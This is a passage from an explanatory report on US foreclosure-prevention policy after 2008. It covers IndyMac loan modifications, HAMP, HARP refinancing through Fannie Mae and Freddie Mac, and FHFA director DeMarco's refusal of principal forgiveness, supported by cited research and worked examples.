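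Even so, a 25% redefault rate is far below the 72% at which modifying the loan in the example stops saving money. If redefaults had doubled, a modification like that one would still have lost less money than foreclosure, provided that few borrowers would have recovered without help.

The August report also put the programme's net benefit at $801 million, or about $36,000 a loan. That total doesn't establish whether creditors gained, because it is the sum of estimates made at the time of each modification. If the test underestimated redefaults, the total is too high. The inspector general had originally planned to examine whether IndyMac's criteria maximised the value of the loans. But the FDIC sold IndyMac to a new company, OneWest Bank, in March 2009, and the auditors instead examined how the buyers of failed banks were applying the method.

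### How the method spread

From November 2008 the FDIC required the buyers of failed banks to run a modification programme for the home loans they acquired. If a loan passed the programme's test, the buyer had to pursue a modification. Most of the bank sales included a shared-loss agreement, under which the FDIC typically covered 80% of the buyer's losses up to a set amount and 95% beyond it. By the end of 2009 the FDIC had 86 such agreements, covering $53.2 billion of home loans. Citigroup also accepted the programme as a condition of its government rescue.

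The buyers had modest results at first. Under the eight agreements that the inspector general examined, 24,853 loans were at least 60 days late or in foreclosure, while 4,348 modifications were complete and 6,492 were in progress. Oversight was also limited. An early draft of the FDIC's monitoring contract included a step for contractors to check a sample of modifications, but the auditors could not find that step in the final version. The FDIC agreed to add it. The FDIC also demanded less of itself than of the buyers. It encouraged but did not require modifications on the roughly 5,500 home loans it still held as receiver, and one official explained that it would own those loans only briefly.

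OneWest attracted the most suspicion. It had bought IndyMac's assets at a $4.7 billion discount, yet the FDIC would reimburse losses based on their full book value, so critics thought it could profit by foreclosing. In January 2011, a letter purportedly from OneWest employees alleged that executives had told staff to reject as many applications as possible. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Audit of OneWest Bank's Loan Modification Program* (2011) found no evidence of such an instruction. OneWest had to absorb more than $2.5 billion of losses before the FDIC paid anything, and it had handled over 98% of 260 randomly chosen loans correctly. The auditors found three borrowers whom OneWest had wrongly turned down. They also thought IndyMac's loans were so poor that many borrowers could not have qualified anyway.

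Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adopted a version of the method on 11 November 2008, two months after the government took custody of them. Among other differences, their borrowers had to be 90 days late instead of 60 and owe at least 90% of the home's value (Mierzewski, DeSimone and Hochberg, 2009, *FDIC's Loan Modification Program and Loss Sharing Proposal*). The companies also suspended foreclosure sales of occupied homes over the winter to give borrowers time to apply.

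### HAMP

The Obama administration extended the method nationwide in March 2009 with the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP). HAMP kept the 31% target and the same order of steps, which was to cut the rate, then lengthen the term, then defer principal, but it let the rate fall to 2%. It also kept the net present value test and required servicers to offer a modification to any eligible borrower whose loan passed it.

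The main new feature was public money. For five years, the Treasury paid private investors half the cost of lowering a borrower's payment from 38% of income to 31%. Servicers received $1,000 for each completed modification and up to $1,000 a year for three more years if the borrower kept paying. Borrowers who paid on time could have $1,000 a year taken off their debt for five years. Some loans passed the test only because of these payments.

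The administration directed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to apply HAMP to the loans they owned or guaranteed. While the two firms were in custody, the Treasury also used them as contractors for the programme, which covered the whole industry. Fannie Mae kept the programme's records and sent out its payments, while Freddie Mac checked whether servicers were following the rules.

Section 110 of the 2008 rescue law had left open how large a loss FHFA could accept to help a homeowner. Holden, Kelly and colleagues, who helped build HAMP's NPV test, report in *The HAMP NPV Model* that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a modification even when the test predicted a loss, as long as the loss was below $5,000. They add that the two companies ran the test as though they received the Treasury's payments to investors, although they received none.

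Lowering the example household's housing costs from 38% of income to 31% saves it $385 a month. The Treasury would pay a private investor half of that for five years, which is worth about $9,800 today, or $5,900 after allowing for a 40% chance of redefault. Fannie Mae would count the $5,900 in its test but never receive it, so a modification that the test scored as a $5,000 loss would cost Fannie Mae about $10,900. The companies also paid the borrowers' rewards from their own funds.

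There is a business case for accepting some of these losses. Foreclosures lower the prices of nearby houses, and a company that guarantees millions of mortgages probably guarantees several on the same street. Fannie Mae would therefore bear part of the damage to the neighbours, which a small investor could ignore. The loan-by-loan test leaves this out, so a modification that narrowly failed it could still have been good for the company. It's much less clear that the effect was worth $10,900 a loan.

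### How much HAMP achieved

HAMP started slowly. In October 2009, when about one mortgage in eight was in foreclosure or default, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) raised serious concerns about the Treasury's efforts. Borrowers had to complete a three-month trial and document their income more fully than at IndyMac, and FDIC officials thought the paperwork was one reason so few trials became permanent. The Treasury had hoped to help three to four million homeowners, but by early 2011 servicers had begun over 1.5 million trials and made more than 670,000 modifications permanent.

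In *Policy Intervention in Debt Renegotiation* (2017), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues estimated HAMP's effect by comparing loans on owner-occupied homes, which were eligible, with loans on investors' properties, which at first were not. After the programme began, modifications rose more among the eligible loans, which suggests that HAMP led servicers to modify loans they otherwise would not have. The programme also prevented a substantial number of foreclosures, but it reached only about a third of the households it was meant for.

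Agarwal and colleagues traced much of the shortfall to a few large servicers, which modified eligible loans at about half the rate of the others. Differences between their borrowers or contracts did not explain the gap. These servicers had also modified fewer loans before HAMP existed, which suggests that the problem lay in how they were organised. If so, a payment of $1,000 per loan was unlikely to fix it quickly.

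That finding suggests one advantage of custody. Bovenzi ran IndyMac's servicing department, so he could reorganise it around modifications, whereas the Treasury could only pay other companies to change. FHFA was in a weaker position than Bovenzi because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac leave servicing to banks and other firms. FHFA's instructions had to pass through the same servicers that were holding HAMP back.

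### Modification without the test

FHFA next asked less of borrowers and servicers. In March 2013 it announced a "streamlined" modification for people at least 90 days late on loans from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. These borrowers did not have to document their income or prove hardship. According to FHFA (2016), the servicer added arrears to the balance, set the rate at the current market level and extended the loan to 40 years. If the borrower owed more than 115% of the home's value, the servicer deferred the excess, up to 30% of the balance.

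The household in the example owes 125% of its home's value, so $24,000 of its debt would be deferred. At a market rate of 4%, it would pay about $1,150 a month on the remaining $276,000. That is less than it paid under the IndyMac terms, though mostly because of the lower market rate. The household would not have been asked about its income.

According to FHFA, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had completed more than 2.7 million actions to prevent foreclosure by 2013, counting from their first full quarter in custody. About half were permanent loan modifications. Just over 435,000 of those modifications came through HAMP, the national programme, so the companies made roughly two-thirds of them outside it.

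Simple rules later became normal. The Vermont Bar Association's training slides on foreclosure mediation (2021) list a fixed percentage cut in the payment, which replaced an income target, and include the line "No more net present value tests". One reasonable argument for the change is that a cheap modification that reaches most borrowers may save more overall than a precise one that many never get because of the paperwork. But without a test on each loan, a custodian can no longer show that a particular modification was worth making. It has to show that the programme saves money on average, which is harder for an outsider to check. A borrower who could afford the old payment might also stop paying for three months to qualify for the new one.

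### Who pays when the interests diverge?

Bair's "win-win" claim was right about a large group of borrowers in 2008. Modifying a mortgage benefits both creditor and borrower when the borrower can afford a reduced payment but would otherwise lose the house, and the house would sell for far less than the debt. The crash made these conditions common. In a strong housing market, a foreclosing lender recovers most of its money, so far fewer modifications would benefit both sides.

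When the interests of borrowers and creditors conflicted at IndyMac, the borrower generally lost. An FDIC spokesman told HousingWire (*IndyMac Modifications Outperform Industry Redefault Standard*, 2009) that getting some borrowers down to 31% of income would have meant "too many concessions", so those households got no modification. The test did not fully protect creditors either, because nobody could tell in advance which borrowers would have caught up unaided or which would redefault. It also treated all the investors in a pool of loans as one. In its guide, the FDIC told servicers to pass deferred principal on to the pool as an immediate loss, which could hurt the investors first in line for losses even if the pool as a whole was better off.

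When a borrower defaults again after a modification, the lender repossesses the house later and usually recovers less from it, and the household has made months of payments on a home it loses anyway. Borrowers whose modifications succeeded could still be worse off than the lower payment suggests, because arrears were added to their balance and they still owed any deferred principal. Mierzewski and colleagues thought some borrowers might refuse a modification for this reason.

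HAMP used taxpayers' money to cover part of the cost of modifications, which made them worthwhile for private investors. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bore the cost themselves, by modifying loans at a predicted loss and counting subsidies that never arrived. Any such loss reduced what they could pay the Treasury or increased what they had to draw from it, so taxpayers probably bore that cost too.

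## How did refinancing through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac work?

Loan modifications mostly went to people who had fallen behind. Other borrowers kept paying on time but could not take advantage of falling interest rates. American households normally do that by refinancing, which means taking out a new loan at the lower rate to pay off the old one, usually without a penalty.

The housing crash blocked refinancing for millions of households. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ordinarily guaranteed a refinanced loan only if its loan-to-value ratio, the debt as a share of the home's current value, was no more than 80%. Borrowers above 80% needed mortgage insurance, and insurers in financial trouble were selling little of it. FHFA (2011) gives the example of a household that owes $200,000 on a house now worth $160,000, a ratio of 125%. To refinance in the usual way, the household would first have had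 to pay $72,000 in cash to cut its debt to $128,000.

On 4 March 2009 FHFA and the Treasury announced the Home Affordable Refinance Program (HARP), which waived the 80% loan-to-value limit for borrowers with no late payments in the past six months and at most one in the past year. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had to own or guarantee the old loan. Borrowers with mortgage insurance could carry it over to the new loan, and those without it did not have to buy any.

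### Why the new guarantee added little risk

If a household owes $200,000 on a house worth $160,000, a new lender would be foolish to refinance the loan. But if Freddie Mac guarantees the existing loan, it would already bear the loss from a default. Refinancing replaces that guarantee with one for about the same amount on the same house, so Freddie Mac's exposure hardly changes while the household's payments fall.

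In FHFA's example, the old loan carries 6.5% interest and costs $1,264 a month. A new thirty-year loan at 4.5% costs $1,013 a month. The household saves $251 a month, or $3,012 a year, before the costs of taking out the new loan.

Two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated what such a saving was worth to the guarantor. Tracy and Wright (2012), in *Payment Changes and Default Risk*, expected HARP to cut the average payment by 26%. They calculated that this would lower the share of borrowers who default within five years by 3.8 percentage points. They assumed that each default costs the guarantor 35.2% of the balance, so the expected saving on a $200,000 loan is

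0.038 × 0.352 × $200,000 ≈ $2,700.

Tracy and Wright's estimate is indirect because they could not follow borrowers from an old fixed-rate loan to a new one. They instead studied people with adjustable-rate mortgages, whose payments fall automatically when interest rates do.

A household that refinances into a new thirty-year loan pays down its debt slowly. The household in the example would need ten years to bring its balance down to $160,000. With a twenty-year loan at 4.25%, it would pay $1,238 a month, still slightly less than before refinancing, and reach that balance in five and a half years. FHFA therefore removed some fees for borrowers who chose shorter loans.

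### Why HARP started slowly

The Treasury and FHFA had estimated that four to five million borrowers could use HARP. By September 2011, only 987,910 had used it, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *Home Affordable Refinance Program* (2013).

Some of the obstacles were in the rules. HARP at first excluded anyone who owed more than 105% of their home's value, a limit raised to 125% in the summer of 2009. Most borrowers had to pay for an appraisal, and the two companies charged extra fees for risky loans, which reduced the savings from refinancing. FHFA had also planned for the programme to last only about fifteen months, which many lenders thought too short to justify hiring staff and advertising.

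Lenders also worried about liability. A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac vouches for its quality, including the accuracy of the borrower's stated income. If the company later finds that the loan broke its rules, it can make the lender buy the loan back. FHFA and the companies could not force lenders to take part in HARP, and few lenders wanted to risk having to buy back a loan on a house worth less than the debt.

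FHFA announced a new version of HARP, often called HARP 2.0, on 24 October 2011. It removed the upper limit on the loan-to-value ratio for fixed-rate loans, cut fees, and replaced many appraisals with computer estimates. It also released lenders from some of their liability for the original loan. Inman (2011) reported that mortgage analysts considered this the most significant change.

In granting this relief, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave up claims that might have covered some of their losses. FHFA argued that the claims had lost most of their value, because defects in a loan usually show up in its first few years and nearly all the eligible borrowers had been paying for more than three. This argument is sensible for old loans whose borrowers had kept paying through a recession, but it applies less to mistakes a lender might make on a new loan.

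### What raised the numbers

The yearly totals below, in thousands, come from the quarterly counts in FHFA's *Fourth Quarter 2018 Refinance Report*.

| Year | HARP refinancings (thousands) | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 197 | Programme opens; limit rises from 105% to 125% |
| 2010 | 455 | |
| 2011 | 438 | HARP 2.0 announced in October |
| 2012 | 1,075 | Lenders can sell loans above 125% for use in securities from June; more relief from liability |
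| 2013 | 893 | Mortgage rates rise from mid-year |
| 2014 | 212 | |
| 2015 | 111 | |
| 2016 | 67 | |
| 2017 | 36 | |
| 2018 | 10 | Programme ends in December |

The total was 3,494,395 refinances. Volume more than doubled in 2012, when the new rules took effect, but mortgage rates also fell to record lows that year, so not all of the increase was due to the rules.

Lower rates encourage everyone to refinance, so HARP's share of all refinancings through the two companies helps to separate the effect of the new rules from that of lower rates. The share rose from 10% in the last quarter of 2011 to 27% in the second quarter of 2012, which suggests that the new rules mattered a good deal.

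Removing the 125% limit explains only part of the increase. About 435,500 borrowers above that limit refinanced through HARP, or 18% of the refinancings after 2011. Most of the others would have met the old limit, so lower fees, less paperwork, reduced liability and cheaper loans must explain why so many more of them refinanced.

Volume fell after mid-2013 as rates rose and the supply of suitable loans ran down. HARP covered only loans from before June 2009, and by June 2018 FHFA counted only 38,818 eligible loans whose borrowers still had a good reason to refinance. FHFA extended the programme seven times, so a scheme planned for fifteen months lasted almost ten years. In 2016 FHFA described one extension as a bridge to a new refinancing product for borrowers with high loan-to-value ratios.

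### Did refinancing prevent defaults?

According to FHFA's own figures, 4.4% of borrowers who refinanced through HARP in June 2013 had fallen at least 90 days behind at some point by September 2018, compared with 8.5% of eligible borrowers who had not refinanced. Refinancing may not explain the whole gap, because people who refinance differ from those who don't. For example, someone who has just lost a job may be unable to get a new loan and is also more likely to default.

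A cutoff date in HARP's rules gave researchers a way round this problem. Borrowers could use HARP only if Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had guaranteed their old loan before 1 June 2009, and nobody gave an official reason for the date. *How Do Mortgage Refinances Affect Debt, Default, and Spending?* (Abel and Fuster, 2018) studied 220,160 borrowers who took out loans in the first half of 2009. The companies guaranteed some of these loans just before the cutoff and others just after it. The two groups had similar credit scores, debts and interest rates, and their default rates did not diverge until the eligible group began refinancing in large numbers. By mid-2013, eligible borrowers were about 30 percentage points more likely to have refinanced than ineligible ones.

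Refinancing cut the average payment by $173 a month, or 11%, and lowered the monthly risk of default by about 40%. A simpler comparison of borrowers who did and did not refinance showed a reduction in default risk of about 80%, but roughly half of that apparent benefit came from differences between the borrowers. Abel and Fuster cite research on Freddie Mac's internal records that used the same cutoff and found a reduction of about 50%.

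Estimates of how much a given payment cut reduces defaults vary more widely. Zhu, Janowiak and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Mortgage Payment Reduction on Default*, compared HARP borrowers and found that a 10% lower payment was associated with a 10–11% lower monthly risk of default. Ehrlich and Perry (2015) used another eligibility date to study a similar federal programme in *Do Large-Scale Refinancing Programs Reduce Mortgage Defaults?*, published by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs. They found a much larger effect, with each 1% cut in the payment lowering the default rate by 2.75%. For the 20% cut in FHFA's example, the first estimate implies about a fifth fewer defaults and the second about half.

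A large percentage reduction in defaults can still save the guarantor little money if few borrowers would have defaulted without refinancing. In Abel and Fuster's sample, refinancing lowered the chance of default by 0.021 to 0.032 percentage points a month, or about 1.3 to 1.9 points over five years. At Tracy and Wright's loss rate, that saves only $900 to $1,350 on a $200,000 loan, at most half of Tracy and Wright's $2,700. The sample probably understates the typical benefit, since its borrowers had good credit scores and already paid fairly low rates.

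Refinancing through HARP roughly halved the default risk of borrowers with low credit scores. It had no discernible effect on the risk of those with high scores, who seldom defaulted. But borrowers with high scores were more likely to refinance, and about half of eligible borrowers never refinanced. HARP therefore missed many of the borrowers whose refinancing would have saved the companies the most money.

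### What households and lenders did with the savings

The Obama administration also hoped that lower payments would revive spending. Abel and Fuster found that for every $100 borrowers saved by refinancing, they borrowed about $60 more, much of it to buy cars or against their homes, and repaid about $40 more of their debt. Since people often borrow to buy something, the new debt is a rough sign of higher spending. Borrowers with low credit scores increased their car and home-equity debt most.

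Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2023), in *Mortgage Refinancing, Consumer Spending, and Competition*, reached a similar conclusion from a different comparison, between loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, which could qualify for HARP, and loans in private pools, which could not. They found that HARP significantly increased refinancing. According to Abel and Fuster's account of an earlier version of the paper, borrowers' car debt grew by an amount equal to 20–22% of the reduction in their mortgage payments. Places with more eligible borrowers had stronger car sales and house prices and fewer foreclosures.

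Agarwal and colleagues also found that lenders used their market power to keep some of the benefit. A household could refinance with the firm that already serviced its loan or with a new lender, but the rules for the two differed at first. If few new lenders wanted the business, the existing servicer could charge more. If the household in FHFA's example had paid 5% instead of 4.5%, its monthly saving would have fallen from $251 to about $190. FHFA later aligned the two sets of rules, and Abel and Fuster think a further relaxation of lenders' liability in January 2013 probably improved competition.

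### Who lost?

Investors lose most of what a borrower gains from a lower interest rate. When the household refinances its 6.5% loan, the investors who own the old mortgage-backed security get their $200,000 back early and have to reinvest it at around 4.5%, so they receive about $4,000 less interest in the first year.

CBO analysts Lucas, Moore and Remy estimated these losses in *An Evaluation of Large-Scale Mortgage Refinancing Programs* (2011) for a hypothetical programme that would add 2.9 million refinancings. The programme covered loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration as well as those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so it was broader than HARP. Private investors stood to lose $13 billion to $15 billion, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CBO Says Private Investors Could Lose $15 Billion* (2011).

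Public bodies also owned many of these bonds. HousingWire reported that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would together lose about $4.5 billion on their holdings. The analysts also expected 111,000 fewer foreclosures, and $3.9 billion less in losses on guarantees and insurance. The expected net cost to the federal government was therefore about $600 million.

Advocates of mass refinancing thought investors had little to complain about. Boyce, Hubbard and Mayer's *CBO Analysis Strengthens Case for Major Refinancing Program* points out that investors bought the bonds knowing borrowers might repay early if rates fell. That is true, and HARP did not change any bond's terms. But an investor who bought after the crash could reasonably have expected borrowers with little equity to be stuck with their old rates. Through HARP, the government made early repayment more likely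 after those investors had bought.

### Was HARP repurposing?

HARP's origins make it look like a policy programme. FHFA described it as part of the Obama administration's Making Home Affordable scheme, which also included HAMP. President Obama spoke of expanding refinancing on 8 September 2011, and FHFA announced HARP 2.0 less than seven weeks later.

FHFA's acting director, Edward DeMarco, gave another explanation the day after Obama's speech. In the *Statement of Edward J. DeMarco on Home Affordable Refinance Program (HARP)* (2011), he said that HARP aimed to prevent defaults and so reduce the companies' credit losses. He called the review of its rules "consistent with our conservator responsibilities". The review had begun before the speech, since FHFA had told the companies on 19 August to work with lenders on improvements.

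Neither the politics nor DeMarco's account settles the matter, since an official can have more than one reason for a decision. A more useful question is whether a company acting only in its own financial interest would have offered the same terms. Tracy and Wright analysed this using the refinancing fee. Suppose 200 borrowers each owe $200,000, each refinancing saves the company $2,700 in expected default losses, and more of them refinance if the fee is lower.

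| Fee on the loan | Refinancings | Fee income | Default losses avoided | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | $400,000 | $270,000 | $670,000 |
| 1% | 150 | $300,000 | $405,000 | $705,000 |
| None | 200 | $0 | $540,000 | $540,000 |

A 2% fee brings in the most fee income, but a company that accounted for defaults would charge 1%. Cutting the fee from 2% to 1% is therefore good conservation, even though it looks like a favour to borrowers. Removing the remaining fee would give up $165,000 for the borrowers' benefit, which would be repurposing. In 2011, FHFA lowered most fees and abolished some only for shorter loans, which carry less risk.

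The main weakness in the case for conservation is that these sums leave out the interest Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost on securities in their own investment portfolios when borrowers refinanced. HousingWire quotes the CBO analysts as finding that the companies' savings on guarantees would roughly offset their costs. If so, a large programme would have made little difference to the companies' finances, and the wish to help households may have been the deciding factor.

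Even so, HARP was closer to ordinary conservation than to repurposing. The companies already bore the risk on every loan they refinanced, and the best evidence shows that lower payments prevented defaults. Their possible losses came mainly from bonds backed by mortgages that borrowers had always been entitled to repay early. By contrast, the companies accepted some predicted losses under HAMP and took on new risk with the 2026 bond purchases. DeMarco could support HARP without choosing between the administration's goal and the companies' finances, so his cooperation is little evidence of what he would do when the two conflicted.

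## Can a custodian refuse a government's request?

DeMarco faced a harder choice over principal forgiveness, which means cancelling part of what a borrower owes. At the end of 2011, about 4.6 million households with loans from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac owed more than their homes were worth. The Treasury and many Democrats in Congress wanted the two companies to cancel some of the excess. DeMarco refused on 31 July 2012, after more than a year and a half of analysis.

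### An abandoned pilot and a new subsidy

Some of Fannie Mae's staff had wanted to try forgiveness. From 2009 they worked with Citibank on a pilot in which Fannie Mae would cut an underwater borrower's debt and take a stake in the home's equity. In a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2012), the Democrats Elijah Cummings and John Tierney quoted internal estimates that the pilot would cost $1.7 million and bring more than $410 million in benefits. Fannie Mae suspended the pilot in July 2010, shortly before it was due to start, and never revived it. According to internal emails, the company could not yet handle the equity stakes. A former employee told the congressmen that the officials who ended the pilot were "philosophically opposed to writing down principal balances".

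The $410 million figure was a forecast by people who wanted the pilot to go ahead. Still, the documents show that some people inside the company supported forgiveness on business grounds, so the demand for it didn't come only from politicians.

Also in 2010, the Treasury added principal forgiveness to HAMP through the Principal Reduction Alternative. The lender first forgave principal, but not below 115% of the home's value. If the monthly payment was still above HAMP's 31% target, the lender then took the usual steps, the last of which was deferral. The target was unchanged, so the borrower's monthly payment was the same with or without forgiveness.

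Fannie Mae was therefore choosing between deferring debt and cancelling it. The household in the earlier example owes $300,000 on a house worth $240,000, which puts $24,000 of its debt above the 115% line. If Fannie Mae defers that $24,000, it can still collect it later. Forgiving it means giving up the money, which benefits the company only if the smaller debt makes the household less likely to default.

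Suppose the deferred $24,000 is worth $12,000 today, because payment is years away, and 60% of such households would keep paying. Forgiveness then costs Fannie Mae

0.60 × $12,000 = $7,200.

If a household that keeps paying is worth $120,000 more to the company than one that defaults, leaving aside the deferred sum, forgiveness has to lower the default rate by

$7,200 ÷ $120,000 = 6 percentage points.

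FHFA made such comparisons in December 2010 and twice in 2011, using HAMP's own model, which assumed that forgiveness reduces defaults. Deferral still came out slightly cheaper. In a January 2012 letter to Cummings, FHFA (2012) added that writing down every underwater loan to the value of the house, a much larger programme than the Treasury had in mind, would cost almost $100 billion. DeMarco thought spending of that kind would "require congressional action". He also said he would reconsider if money from elsewhere changed the result for taxpayers.

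The Treasury soon tripled what it paid investors who forgave principal and, for the first time, offered the payments to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

### FHFA's analysis

DeMarco presented preliminary results on principal forgiveness at the Brookings Institution in April 2012. According to HousingWire's *FHFA refuses principal reduction Fannie Freddie*, forgiveness would save Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac up to $1.7 billion, but the Treasury would pay them $3.8 billion, leaving taxpayers $2.1 billion worse off. The Treasury objected that FHFA had applied forgiveness to its whole pool of about 700,000 underwater loans, while a sensible servicer would use it only on loans where it beat the other options.

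FHFA's final analysis made that loan-by-loan choice, and the result changed sign. The figures below compare it with ordinary HAMP modifications.

| Share of eligible borrowers taking part | Loans | Gain to the companies | Treasury subsidy | Net gain to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 497,000 | $3.6 billion | $2.7 billion | nearly $1 billion |
| 50% | 248,000 | $1.8 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
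| 25% | 124,000 | $0.9 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 15% | 74,000 | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion |

Most of the companies' gain was the subsidy itself, which moved public money from one account to another. FHFA thought full participation was unrealistic and put the best case at $500 million. It also lacked up-to-date figures on borrowers' incomes, and taxpayers would have lost money under another plausible assumption about those incomes.

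FHFA's *Review of Options Available for Underwater Borrowers and Principal Forgiveness* compares these sums with the help the companies already offered. About 80% of their underwater borrowers were still paying on time and could refinance through HARP. Those who had lost income could get a loan modification with deferred principal. Those who could not or would not pay could sell the house for less than the debt, and the company would usually forgive the rest. Forgiveness under HAMP would mainly have changed the terms for those who had lost income, and a standard modification would already cut their payments by as much.

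FHFA doubted even the $500 million, because most of it came from borrowers who had not made a payment for over a year, and loan modifications rarely succeed with such borrowers. Setting up the programme would cost the companies $70 million to $90 million and take a year or more.

FHFA's largest worry about the near term was that borrowers who could afford their mortgages would stop paying to qualify. Their forgiveness would be a pure loss, because they would otherwise have repaid in full. At an average of $26,000 each, the number needed to wipe out the best-case gain is

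$500 million ÷ $26,000 ≈ 19,000,

or 1.3% of the 1.4 million borrowers who were up to date and might have been eligible. With lower participation or larger write-downs, as few as 3,000 would have been enough. In the letter announcing his decision, FHFA (2012), DeMarco also argued that cancelling debts would make investors trust mortgage contracts less and so raise the cost of future loans. He offered no estimate of that effect.

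### The Treasury's reply

Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner answered the same day. According to Swanson's *Tensions Escalate as DeMarco, Geithner Argue Merits of Principal Reduction*, he called FHFA's numbers "selective" and pointed to the top row of the table, which listed half a million homeowners and savings of up to $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulator nixes push to cut mortgage debt of troubled homeowners* (2012) reported that other critics also used FHFA's figures to argue against the agency.

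The gap between $500 million and $1 billion mattered less than it seemed, because halving participation halves the gain but doesn't turn it into a loss. A wave of deliberate defaults could cause a loss, and so could a mistake in the model's assumption that forgiveness prevents defaults.

Swanson's *The Pros and Cons of Principal Reduction* summarises a memo in which Geithner's housing adviser, Michael Stegman, addressed both points. He argued that borrowers who defaulted on purpose would ruin their credit and might have to lie about hardship, with no guarantee of forgiveness. The Treasury was willing to add a test of borrowers' assets and offered to pay the administrative costs. Stegman also cited an analysis of HAMP loans which, after adjusting for differences between borrowers, found fewer redefaults in the first six months where lenders had forgiven principal. He argued that private banks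 were forgiving principal despite facing the same risk of deliberate default.

DeMarco reasonably answered that a bank can choose borrowers quietly, whereas Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to publish rules for more than a thousand servicers. Some of the lenders that critics cited had also bought their loans at a discount, so they could forgive debt and still make a profit. But Iowa's attorney general, Tom Miller, pointed out that the five largest servicers had made 82,000 principal reductions under a well-publicised legal settlement, and said the feared defaults had not followed.

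### Why the refusal held

Geithner could not overrule DeMarco. In his letter, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Why “Firing Ed DeMarco” is No Solution to FHFA Refusal to Engage* (2012), he conceded that DeMarco had "the sole legal authority to make this decision". More than 117,000 people signed a petition for DeMarco's removal. Housing secretary Shaun Donovan replied that the president had no power to fire DeMarco, according to American Banker's *Donovan*.

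Donovan was probably wrong about the law. Nine years later, the Supreme Court held in *Collins v. Yellen* that the restriction on dismissing FHFA's director "does not extend to an Acting Director" (text on Justia), so Obama could have removed DeMarco at any time.

Still, replacing DeMarco would have been difficult. An acting replacement had to be one of FHFA's deputy directors, who might have made the same decision. A permanent director needed the Senate's approval, and Republicans had already blocked Obama's nominee, Joseph Smith. DeMarco was also a career official who could probably have returned to his old job as a deputy director, so he had less to lose than most agency heads. And he had allies in Congress, including Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, who supported him in the committee's *Oversight Chairman Issa Statement on FHFA Decision Not to Implement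 Mortgage Principal* (2012).

In *Addressing the Weak Housing Market*, DeMarco (2012) repeated at Brookings FHFA's view that conserving assets meant minimising taxpayers' losses. That view gave him a principled reason to refuse the Treasury's request. It limited what borrowers could expect, but it covered more than the companies' own interests. By FHFA's central estimates, the companies would have gained at least $500 million from the programme, so a conservator who cared only about restoring their finances would have had a good reason to take the Treasury's money. DeMarco turned it down largely because the gain came from taxpayers. Section 110 gave him some support, since its net present value clause refers to value "to the taxpayer".

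He also published his analysis, along with separate studies by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. His critics took their best figures from these documents, but publishing them also made his decision hard to dismiss as mere obstruction, because anyone could see the assumptions behind it. Cummings and Tierney complained, however, that they had waited more than five months for documents he had promised, and that he had not told their committee about the Citibank pilot.

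### Who was right about defaults?

Other lenders did use the Treasury's programme, forgiving principal for about 241,000 borrowers. Ganong and Noel (2018) used these borrowers' records in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* to separate the effect of owing less from the effect of paying less each month.

Lenders chose which borrowers received forgiveness, so simply comparing those who received it with those who didn't would mislead. Ganong and Noel instead used the Treasury formula that servicers applied to calculate whether forgiveness or an ordinary modification was better for the investor. Borrowers for whom the formula slightly favored forgiveness were 41 percentage points more likely to receive it than otherwise similar borrowers for whom it slightly favored an ordinary modification. At the cutoff between the two groups, forgiveness rose by $30,000 while monthly payments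 stayed the same.

The extra forgiveness made no detectable difference to defaults over an average of about three years. The estimated effect was less than one percentage point, and Ganong and Noel could rule out a reduction of more than five points. That limit is below both the 6.6 points the Treasury's model had predicted and the six points Fannie Mae needed to break even in the example above.

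They also calculated what the subsidy bought. The government spent about $10,000 on each extra write-down of this size, which prevented at most 1.8 completed foreclosures per hundred borrowers. That comes to at least

$10,000 ÷ 0.018 ≈ $556,000

for each foreclosure avoided.

Ganong and Noel used a different cutoff to measure the effect of lower payments. HAMP was open only to borrowers whose housing payments exceeded 31% of income, and it gave those just above the cutoff only a small cut. Borrowers just below the cutoff could get a modification designed by Chase or by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which cut payments by 18 percentage points more, mainly by lengthening the loan. The total value of what they owed barely changed. Their default rate was six percentage points lower than the 32% rate among borrowers just above the cutoff.

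So most of these borrowers defaulted because they ran short of cash, and reducing their debt without lowering their monthly payments did little for them. DeMarco was right on the main question. Fannie Mae's own data had suggested the same in 2012. A year after a HAMP modification, between 72% and 76% of borrowers were performing, whatever their debt relative to the home's value, but the share rose from 60% for payment cuts under 10% to 79% for cuts over 30%. FHFA admitted that these raw comparisons weren't definitive, but they were a better guide than the model both sides used to forecast the savings.

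The study gives less support to DeMarco's fear of deliberate defaults. If borrowers seldom walk away from a mortgage just because they are underwater, fewer may deliberately miss payments to get a write-down than he feared. But Ganong and Noel did not test this directly, and having $26,000 cancelled while keeping the house is more tempting than walking away. FHFA's threshold was also only 1.3%, so even a small number of deliberate defaults would have mattered.

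The study also does not show that forgiveness could never work. Most borrowers in it still owed more than their homes were worth after the forgiveness, so they could not avoid default by selling. Forgiving enough to change that would have cost about $100,000 per borrower. The abandoned Citibank pilot was meant to restore borrowers' equity in return for a stake in the home, and nobody has evidence on how it would have performed.

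### What DeMarco's successor did

Pressure on DeMarco continued after the 2012 election. In February 2013, 45 members of the House sent a letter asking President Obama for a permanent director (Orrick's *House Democrats Urge President Obama to Nominate FHFA Director* (2013)). Nine state attorneys general made the same request in March, and by then Obama was reportedly considering Melvin Watt, a Democratic congressman from North Carolina (Orrick's *Debate over FHFA Leadership Resurfaces* (2013)).

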